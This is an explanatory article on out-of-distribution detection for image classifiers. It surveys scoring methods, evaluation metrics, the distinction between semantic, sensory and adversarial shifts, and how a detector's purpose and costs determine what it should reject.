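# What should an out-of-distribution detector reject? Semantic, sensory and adversarial inputs and the purpose of detection

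## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in machine learning is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a model learned from. A detector runs alongside the model and decides which inputs the model may answer and which to reject. Rejecting an input can mean discarding it, asking a person or falling back on a safer system. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that receives users' selfies and a self-driving car that meets a scene unlike any in its training and should hand over to the driver. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

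### A classifier that has to choose

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of answers. Suppose a team trains a neural network to tell cats from dogs. For every image $x$ the network produces two numbers, the logits, one for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Here $z_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, and the sum runs over all the classes the network was trained on. The probabilities always add up to one, so given a picture of an airplane, the network must divide all the probability between "cat" and "dog".

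The network can label the airplane a cat with high confidence instead of splitting its prediction evenly between the two classes, which would at least signal doubt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that training rewarded the network only for picking up features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has some of the features that count towards "cat", such as pointed shapes, the network will confidently label it a cat, however little it resembles one. Such a model is built on the premise that the classes in the training data are all the classes there are, which is usually called the closed set assumption (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

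The effect appears even on inputs with no content. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability, though misleading at face value, still tends to be lower on strange inputs than on inputs the network classifies correctly. A detector can use this difference to flag strange inputs.

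The "distribution" in the name is the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which assigns a probability to every pairing of an input $X$ with a label $Y$. One can picture it as the process that supplied the training set, producing cat photographs labelled "cat" and dog photographs labelled "dog", each with a certain frequency. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from that process, and an OOD input comes from a different one. An OOD input might show a new kind of object or a familiar object that looks different, or somebody might have tampered with it.

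Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and supplied their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a second distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has almost none, as with pictures of cars when the training dataset contains animals. Nobody can check this condition directly on real data, because $P(X,Y)$ is unknown and only samples from it are available. Benchmarks instead treat a held-out part of the training dataset as ID.

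### The score and the threshold

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$, which is a single number for each input, and a threshold $\lambda$. In the form Zhang and colleagues use, the rule is:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } s(x) < \lambda$$

The detector treats inputs with higher scores as more likely to be OOD. Raising the threshold $\lambda$ causes fewer false alarms but more missed OOD inputs. Developers don't have the OOD inputs that the detector will face, so they commonly set $\lambda$ using only ID data, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of held-out ID images.

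In principle there is a best possible score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall a classical result of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which no score can beat the likelihood ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

that is, how probable the input is under the OOD distribution divided by how probable it is under the ID distribution. At any given rate of false alarms, this score catches the largest share of OOD inputs. The catch is the numerator. To compute it, one has to know which OOD inputs will arrive, and a score that is optimal against pictures of airplanes need not be optimal against blurred pictures of cats.

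Practical scores use numbers that the classifier already computes instead of either density. Three such scores recur throughout the literature. Their original definitions differ in sign, so the formulas below adjust the signs to make higher values more suspicious.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** This is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

It measures how far the classifier falls short of full confidence in its top class.

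**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed working with the logits before the softmax:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

(The general version has a temperature parameter, which equals 1 here.) The energy is higher when the logits give less support to the known classes taken together. It can differ between images that get the same MSP score. If a two-class network outputs logits of 2 and 0 for one image and 12 and 10 for another, the top softmax probability is 0.88 both times, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. The energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, so the first image looks much more suspicious by this score.

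Liu and colleagues show the same thing with two real images, one from the classifier's own dataset and one of a house number. The top probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that training tends to lower the energy of training inputs. This isn't guaranteed, because the standard training loss depends on the softmax output, which stays the same if every logit for an image shifts by the same amount.

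**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went one step further back into the network. Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its feature vector $h(x)$. Their method takes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how the features scatter around those averages. The score is

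$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis detector measures the squared distance in feature space from the image to the nearest class average, scaled by how much training images normally vary in each direction. A deviation therefore counts for more along a direction in which training images hardly vary than along one in which they vary a great deal. The full method of Lee and colleagues also perturbs the input slightly and combines scores from several layers of the network.

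### One dataset against another

To test a detector, researchers need inputs that they know to be OOD. They usually train a classifier on one public dataset and take the OOD images from another, a practice that goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. In a standard pairing, the ID images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and the OOD images come from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The detector assigns a score to every test image from both, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate the two datasets. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected that progress on such tests may only reflect better detection of the quirks of particular datasets.

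The in-distribution and OOD datasets must not share classes, so overlapping images have to be removed. For their CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from the OOD dataset Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the OOD dataset Places365 because the images' content overlapped with CIFAR.

Benchmarks also grade OOD data by difficulty. *Near-OOD* inputs resemble the ID data and *far-OOD* inputs do not. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover such a wide range, they could not separate near from far by meaning there. Instead, they put the datasets on which existing detectors did poorly in the near group. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means little more than "hard", and explaining a detector's failure there by the nearness of the inputs would be circular.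 In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data also differ obviously in style or domain. A more recent dataset, *ICONIC-444* (2026), has four grades: near, far, "extreme" and "synthetic".

### Measuring the separation

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the field's main metric.

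The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Suppose three OOD images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ID images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs (0.4 against 0.5 is the exception), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

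*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes AUROC figures for all three scores with ImageNet as ID:

| OOD dataset | Group | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| NINCO | near | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Textures | far | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

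Energy does modestly better than MSP on the far datasets but not on the near ones. The Mahalanobis score is the best of the three on textures but well behind the other two on every other dataset, and on SSB-hard it is no better than guessing. Averaging the five rows would hide these differences between datasets.

The AUROC covers every threshold at once, whereas a working detector has only one. Papers therefore add a figure for a single operating point, usually under the name FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Unfortunately the name covers two different measurements. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers call the OOD inputs "positive", others call the ID inputs "positive", and a few do not say which. The AUROC comes out the same either way. FPR95 does not:

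- With OOD as positive, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected.
- With ID as positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

Even a paper's stated convention can be misleading. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, declares OOD inputs positive but then fixes the 95% rate on ID data. From here on, OOD is the positive class, and the main measure is the *false-alarm rate at 95% detection*. Results that treat ID as positive need translating. For example, Liu and colleagues, who use that convention, report that energy lowered FPR95 from 51% to 33% on average over six OOD datasets. This means that the detector missed a third of the OOD images instead of half, with false alarms held at 5%.

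A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a usable threshold. When Lee and colleagues tested MSP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.90, but it detected only 32% of the SVHN images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a similar gap with ODIN, a refinement of MSP, when they held one threshold fixed across several OOD datasets, as anyone deploying a detector would have to. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11% of those from LSUN (a dataset of scenes) and 51% of those from SVHN. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, which differ far less than the miss rates.

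### When OOD inputs are rare

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common OOD inputs are. The person who has to deal with the alarms cares very much about that, and the measure that reflects it is *precision*, the share of alarms that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{OOD inputs rejected}}{\text{all inputs rejected}}$$

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be a strong result on most benchmarks. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are OOD, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 999,000 ID inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1.9%.

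On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the same detector would have a precision of 95%, because precision depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. When only 0.1% of inputs are OOD and detection stays at 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be right. Accuracy is no help either, since a detector that never rejects anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

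Ahmed and Courville left AUROC out of their evaluation because it ignores the imbalance between in-distribution and OOD inputs, and so looks optimistic when OOD inputs are few. They instead reported average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. But average precision depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, which seldom resembles the mix in deployment. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's original experiments, with CIFAR-10 against a dataset of scenes, about two thirds of the test images were OOD, so a detector that rejected images at random would have had a precision of 67%.

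## How do semantic, sensory and adversarial inputs differ?

Three very different images can count as OOD for a classifier trained on photographs of two classes, dogs and vehicles. A photograph of a cat is a semantic OOD input because neither label is right for it. A pencil sketch of a dog is a sensory OOD input because "dog" is the right label, but the sketch looks unlike the training photographs. A photograph of a dog is an adversarial OOD input if somebody has subtly altered it to make the classifier go wrong, even though a person would see an ordinary photograph of a dog.

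### What changes in each case

The usual definitions of "semantic" and "sensory" start from the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. Yang and colleagues divide changes in it into those that affect only $P(X)$, the probabilities of the inputs (sensory), and those that also affect $P(Y)$, the probabilities of the labels (semantic). Semantic changes affect both because new images appear with new kinds of object.

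A change in $P(Y)$ is too loose a definition of a semantic shift, though. If dogs go from 50% of the inputs to 80%, $P(Y)$ changes, but no new class has appeared. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set such cases apart as "label shift". Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a stricter condition, which is that the training labels and the test labels have nothing in common:

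$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

For a single image, this means that its correct label is not one of the classes the classifier knows.

In a sensory shift, the images change and the labelling rule does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A training set of photographs contains no sketches, so it does not determine $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ for a sketch. In practice, the second condition means that people would still label a sketch of a dog as "dog".

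Most papers call this *covariate shift*. In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. The term can cover more than an image's appearance. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and even the patient group as covariates, because none of them changes the class of the target.

Appearance also changes by degrees, and the definition has no natural cut-off. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. They ask whether the images from the first step, most of which the classifier still got right, should already count as OOD, and they find no simple answer.

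For adversarial inputs, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on the two subjects together, give the standard definition:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image $x$. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, and the last condition requires the classifier $f$ to give the altered image a different label. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 for two of the attacks in its CIFAR-10 experiments, so no colour value can change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

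One of the simplest ways to find such a change uses the classifier's own loss $J$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. The attacker changes every value in that direction by the maximum allowed amount. The effects of these thousands of tiny changes add up, whereas those of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

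Of the three definitions, only the adversarial one depends on the network $f$. A cat is outside the classes "dog" and "vehicle", and a sketch differs from the training photographs, whichever network is used. An altered photograph is adversarial with respect to a particular network.

### Where the words come from

In 2019, Ahmed and Courville used the term "semantic anomalies" for changes they thought a detector should flag, such as a new kind of object. They wanted models to cope with all other, "non-semantic" changes, such as those caused by a different camera or image compression. An input can have both kinds of change, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) tested them separately and in combination. With photographs of some classes as in-distribution data, photographs of other classes had a semantic shift, sketches of the original classes had a non-semantic shift, and sketches of the other classes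 had both.

The term "sensory" came from anomaly detection, the older field of finding unusual observations of any kind, from card fraud to damaged products. Researchers in that field already distinguished single odd observations, observations that are odd only in their context (a day below freezing in the Amazon rainforest) and groups of observations that are odd together. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) added *low-level sensory* and *high-level semantic* anomalies. The levels refer to a hierarchy of features, which runs from edges and textures up to objects and scenes in images, and from characters up to topics in text. Low-level anomalies include a cut in a carpet and a typing error, while high-level anomalies include a dog among cats and a news article posted in the wrong place.

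The distinction mattered to Ruff and colleagues because images with similar pixels can differ in meaning, and vice versa. In their example, a white cat is closer in raw pixels to a dog than to the other cats. A detector that compares raw pixels might therefore catch the cut carpet but miss the dog.

Yang and colleagues adopted this split for their survey and equated sensory anomalies with covariate shift, which made the term much broader. It now covers a sketch of a dog as well as a local defect like a cut in a carpet, because the kind of object stays the same in both cases. Equating the two also combined opposite goals, since a carpet inspector wants to find the cut, while Ahmed and Courville want a model to ignore differences caused by the camera.

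Researchers still use the semantic/covariate split, for instance in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal instead propose four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They object that the ambiguity of "OOD" lets people believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases.

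### Are adversarial inputs a kind of sensory input?

Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, along with changes of style and domain. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the label is valid and only the pixels have changed. They also list adversarial defence as a use of sensory anomaly detection, with forgery recognition and industrial inspection. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) classifies adversarial examples similarly, but describes the shift as artificial and typically aimed at a specific model.

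Guérin and colleagues instead list novelty, covariate shift and adversarial attack as three separate ideas of what makes an input OOD. They distinguish adversarial attack from covariate shift by "the malicious intent to generate imperceptible perturbations". Karunanayake and colleagues take an intermediate view, putting adversarial inputs under covariate shift but saying that malicious intent sets them apart from other covariate-shifted inputs.

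Intent is a poor test of whether a single image is adversarial, because it can't be determined from the pixels. If a faulty sensor and an attacker produced the same picture, the classifier would receive identical numbers. Guérin and colleagues ask whether changing random pixels, and so causing a few extra errors, counts as an adversarial attack. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a "natural adversarial example" with no attacker, in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky before a fatal crash in 2016.

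Intent matters more once a detector is in use, because an attacker who learns of it can look for inputs that get past it. Fog does not change when engineers improve a fog detector. Lorenz and colleagues note that attackers consistently adapt to specific defences. In the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the attacker controls the numerator and can change it after the developers have fixed the score. Good results on past attacks are therefore weaker evidence of future performance than good results on past fog.

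Jaziri and colleagues, who also count adversarial perturbations as covariate shift, point out that an adversarial image has nearly the same pixels as a normal one but produces drastically different activity inside the network. Adding a few black pixels can do the reverse, changing the image obviously but the network's activity hardly at all. A detector that uses only the pixels or only the activity will miss one of these two changes. In their view, this explains why researchers have often treated adversarial detection as a separate branch.

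Some attacks also don't fit the "sensory" category. An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat until the detector accepts it. If the image has no valid label, it doesn't meet the definition of a sensory input. Karunanayake and colleagues place such inputs at the intersection of semantic and covariate shift.

Lorenz and colleagues run into the opposite problem by adopting a rule that small alterations never change whether an image is in-distribution or OOD. Under this rule, a detector that rejected the altered dog would be raising a false alarm, yet their experiments test whether 16 detectors can flag such images. They try to distinguish these images by adding a condition that the classifier must attend to different parts of the original and the altered image. But one of their attacks, DeepFool, left many of the classifier's attention maps almost unchanged.

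Classifying an adversarial input as covariate shift means that its label is still valid, so a sufficiently robust classifier could answer "dog" instead of rejecting the image. A separate adversarial category describes how the input was made and whether its maker can respond. It seems clearest to use "adversarial" only for an input's origin, and to ask separately whether the input has a valid label. An altered image of a dog is then adversarial with a valid label, while an altered image of a cat is both adversarial and semantic because it has no valid label.

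### One classifier and six inputs

The table applies the categories to the dog-and-vehicle classifier.

| Input | Usual category | What the category leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | Semantic | Whether the classifier has learned "dog" or "animal" |
| A sketch of a dog | Sensory | Whether the classifier should handle drawings |
| A dog blurred past recognition | Sensory, by its cause | Whether "dog" is still the right label |
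| A dog beside a car | None clearly | Which of two valid labels is correct |
| A computer-generated dog | Sensory | Whether "dog" means a picture of a dog or a real dog |
| An imperceptibly altered dog | Adversarial, often also sensory | Which models it fools |

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky use the cat example to show that even an input from a new class can be hard to categorize. A network can separate dogs from vehicles by learning to separate animals from vehicles, and to that network a cat is an unfamiliar example of a known class. They call this a *semantically-grounded covariate shift*, in which the class is new according to the labels but not according to the boundary the network has learned.

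Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky dealt with doubtful cases by keeping them out of their dataset. ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. For every pair of known classes, they found the nearest common ancestor, then broadened each class to a concept one level below such an ancestor. This gave the most general categories a classifier could have learned and still told the known classes apart, and they chose OOD classes with those categories in mind. They also removed everything under "organism", because WordNet classifies living things inconsistently (for example, "herbivore" is not an ancestor of "cattle"). The dataset is unusually clean, but it has no animals, so it cannot show how detectors handle the cat.

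Even when people agree on the class names, they may mislabel images. Human labellers can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they see the two side by side, so an image labelled "viola" may show a violin. If violins are in-distribution and violas are not, a detector is right to accept that image, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

It is clear which category the sketch belongs to, but not whether a detector should reject it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such inputs "covariate-shifted ID", meaning that they still belong to the in-distribution classes and that a model should generalize to them. On that view, the sketch is not OOD. Other researchers avoid the question. Yang and colleagues describe a "not-hotdog detector" whose designers consider only realistic images and assume that it will never receive a sketch.

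Under a sensory shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Severe blur doesn't fit this definition. If a person can no longer recognize the dog in a blurred photo, $P(y \mid x)$ has changed too, even though the file may still be labelled "dog". The shift isn't semantic either, because no new class has appeared. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a very bright image in their series is "still a dog". *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to decide. It defines in-distribution inputs by the *intended distribution*, the images that contain information relevant to the known classes, whether or not the training set had any like them. A bird on snow is therefore in-distribution for a bird classifier trained on birds in trees and in the sky. An image too blurred or too dark to label is OOD, as is an image with no bird.

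The image of the dog beside the car has two valid labels, but the classifier can give only one. If the task is to name the main object, the car is background, and an unusual background should not matter. If the task is to describe the whole scene, the right answer is "dog and vehicle", which is not one of the classifier's classes. Ahmed and Courville make the same point with a bed in the middle of a kitchen. The bed is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognize it.

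Whether a detector should accept a generated image of a dog as a dog depends on the detector's purpose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduces a dataset of 64 groups of 5,000 generated images. Each image contains an object with an ImageNet label, and the groups differ in their degree of semantic and covariate shift. A generated dog counts as a dog in this dataset, but Yang and colleagues list image forensics among the uses of sensory anomaly detection, and a detector used to find fakes should reject the same image.

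The altered dog image is adversarial for the network that the attacker used. A second network may label it correctly, but Lorenz and colleagues note that adversarial examples transfer effectively from one model to another.

### Defining "semantic" by what separates the classes

If the cat is ambiguous because nobody knows what the classifier has learned, one remedy is to define "semantic" by the differences that the classifier needs for its task. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, do this formally. In the simplest version, the inputs of each class $i$ form a round cloud (a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction) around a centre $\mu_i$. With $k$ classes, the *semantic difference space* is

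$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \ldots,\; \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

This is the set of all combinations of the differences between class centres. The covariate space consists of the directions at right angles to all of these. With only dogs and vehicles, $S$ is a single line running from the dog centre to the vehicle centre.

Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a linear classifier trained to convergence ignores every direction outside $S$. If the centres of the cats and dogs differ only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, and no score computed from the outputs can separate them. If cats instead lie partway along the line from dogs to vehicles, the outputs will differ and a detector can use the difference.

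They illustrated this with artificial data in four dimensions. The first two coordinates separated four known classes, with centres at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$. The last two were the same for all the classes, with centre $(2, 2)$. Long and colleagues then created new classes and compared them with the known class centred at $(2, 2, 2, 2)$:

- A new class at $(2, 2, -2, -2)$ lay more than five standard deviations away, entirely in the covariate space. Three output-based detectors, including MSP and energy, had AUROCs of about 0.50.
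- A new class at $(0, 2, 2, 2)$ lay only two standard deviations away, but inside the semantic difference space. The same detectors had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.78.

In the first case, the detectors that failed all used the classifier's outputs. Long and colleagues left out feature-based methods because the features were the raw coordinates. A detector that measured distances between those coordinates would have easily found the far-away class.

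A test on real photographs gave a similar result. Long and colleagues took 100 dog breeds from ImageNet and trained one set of networks to tell the breeds apart. For another set, they merged the breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested both sets of networks on 26 new breeds. With the merged class, all 15 detection methods had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53. With separate breeds, the range was 0.59 to 0.77. Whether a detector can pick out an unseen breed therefore depends on how finely the training images were labelled.

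The theory fits less well when the style of the images changes. Long and colleagues trained networks to recognize 300 kinds of object in five styles, then tested them on the same kinds of object in a sixth. Style is irrelevant to naming objects, so a change of style should fall in the covariate space and go undetected. Clip art nearly did go undetected, with an AUROC of 0.53 for MSP, but the AUROC for quick line drawings was 0.80. The networks could still name 62% of the clip-art objects, but only 15% of the drawn ones. Long and colleagues conclude that the drawings also differ from the other styles within the semantic difference space. That is plausible, since a rough drawing loses many of the features that identify an object, but it means that one has to test a trained model to find out which space a change of style falls in.

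The detectors that Long and colleagues tested also did well at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, with AUROCs of up to 0.86, although the labels of these images are still valid. They suggest that training may have introduced unintended factors into the space. Their theorem for non-linear models assumes independent inputs, among other things, and they describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case rather than a full account of how modern networks train.

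The proposal gives a principled way to decide about the cat, by checking whether it differs from dogs in any way that helps to separate dogs from vehicles. The answer shows whether a detector based on this classifier can be expected to notice the cat. Long and colleagues go further and say that it is inappropriate for a benchmark to treat a new breed as OOD for a classifier whose training labels do not distinguish breeds. Someone who needs to detect new breeds could accept all of their evidence and conclude instead that the classifier needs finer labels.

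## Why must the purpose be stated before a detector can be judged?

Every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way, such as lighting, camera, compression, background or kind of object, so a detector that rejected every difference would reject every photograph. A useful detector has to ignore most differences, and Ahmed and Courville argued that only a task can determine which ones. The images alone don't show which differences matter, because a difference that is decisive for one use may be irrelevant to another. They concluded that without a context, OOD detection is "too broad to be meaningful".

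Ahmed and Courville give the example of a photograph of a kitchen with a bed in it, which is an anomaly for a scene classifier but not for an object classifier. They add that anyone who wants the object classifier to be less sure of the bed because of the room is in effect asking for a biased model.

They then list applications in which a detector has a clear job, which is to detect a new kind of object. Naturalists upload photographs to sites such as iNaturalist, where a possible new species should go to an expert instead of being labelled as a known one. Camera traps can warn caretakers of an invasive species. An online diagnosis tool should detect a disease that is new to it, and a microbiology lab needs to detect a new strain of a pathogen. They also imagine a self-driving car that meets a new kind of vehicle, which moves differently from familiar ones, though they call this case contrived.

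Ahmed and Courville conclude that OOD detection is well motivated only when the shift is semantic, but the argument from context doesn't establish this by itself. They call any factor "semantic" if it matters in the assumed context. Traces of editing software matter to someone checking photographs for forgery, yet most researchers would call those traces sensory. The narrower claim, that detectors should look for new kinds of object, rests on four assumptions that Ahmed and Courville state: practical anomalies are semantic, they are rare, missing one is worse than raising a false alarm, and nobody has examples of them in advance. A hospital whose staff already face too many false alarms might reject the third assumption and accept the rest.

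The point about context is now fairly standard. In their survey, Yang and colleagues define OOD detection in a way that requires "distribution" to be well defined for the application. They say it should mean the distribution of labels for most tasks, but they accept that detecting covariate shift is reasonable for some, usually because of high risk or privacy.

### Putting costs on a purpose

To turn a purpose into a decision, somebody has to attach costs to it. Suppose that accepting an input costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ if a particular bad event has occurred, such as a wrong label, and nothing otherwise. Rejecting the input costs $c_{\text{reject}}$ in either case, because a person then has to look at it. The cheaper choice on average is:

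$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \; P(\text{bad event} \mid x)\; c_{\text{miss}} > c_{\text{reject}}$$

The detector should reject the input when the probability of the bad event exceeds $c_{\text{reject}}/c_{\text{miss}}$. This rule is a form of the *reject option*, which Chow analysed in a 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) cites Chow's paper for the idea of abstaining on OOD inputs. In Chow's version the bad event is a wrong label, but the same arithmetic works for any event that makes accepting an input harmful.

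In an invented example, a classifier has labelled a blurred photograph "dog". There is a 20% chance that the label is wrong, a 1% chance that the animal belongs to a species the classifier doesn't know, and a 3% chance that somebody edited the photograph and blurred it to hide the edit. Having an expert look at the photograph costs 1 unit.

| Purpose | Bad event | Probability | Cost if missed | Expected cost of accepting | Verdict |
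|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new species | The species is new | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Avoiding wrong answers | The label is wrong | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | Reject |
| Catching tampering | Somebody edited the image | 3% | 20 | 0.6 | Accept |

The photograph and what we know about it are the same in each row, but only the second purpose, rejecting whatever the model gets wrong, justifies paying for the expert. Guérin and colleagues treat that purpose as a separate task from OOD detection.

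The verdict depends on the size of the losses as well as the purpose. An insurer that loses 100 units on every forged photograph should reject this one, since the expected loss from accepting it is 3. An expedition that counts a missed species as a loss of 150 units should reject it too.

Using a single detector and adjusting its threshold for each purpose can fail, as a second photograph shows. It is a sharp picture of a strange animal, with a 90% chance of showing a new species and a 1% chance of having been edited. Someone looking for new species should find it far more suspicious than the blurred dog, but someone looking for tampering should find it less suspicious, because the dog photograph has a 3% chance of having been edited. A detector that gives each image one score must rank one photograph above the other. Either order is wrong for one of the purposes, and changing the threshold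 doesn't change the order.

### Why there is no single best score

In practice, a detector has to estimate such probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD in whichever sense matters to the user. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use Bayes' rule to derive the probability that a given input is one of them:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \dfrac{p_{\text{id}}(x)}{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}}$$

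Putting this into the cost rule and rearranging gives:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \; \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{reject}}}{c_{\text{miss}} - c_{\text{reject}}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is also the best score under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The costs and the frequency of OOD inputs appear only on the right, so they affect only the threshold. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a new species, and missing one costs 50 times as much as a check, the detector should reject a photograph once the ratio exceeds about 20. The choice of what to detect determines $p_{\text{ood}}$ on the left, so it changes how the detector ranks its inputs, and the AUROC depends only on that ranking.

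Because $p_{\text{ood}}$ is usually unknown, a developer may leave it out, fit a model of $p_{\text{id}}$ to the training data, and reject inputs to which the model assigns a low density. Valdenegro-Toro still describes density estimation as the best possible OOD detection method in theory, limited by the difficulty of estimating densities well.

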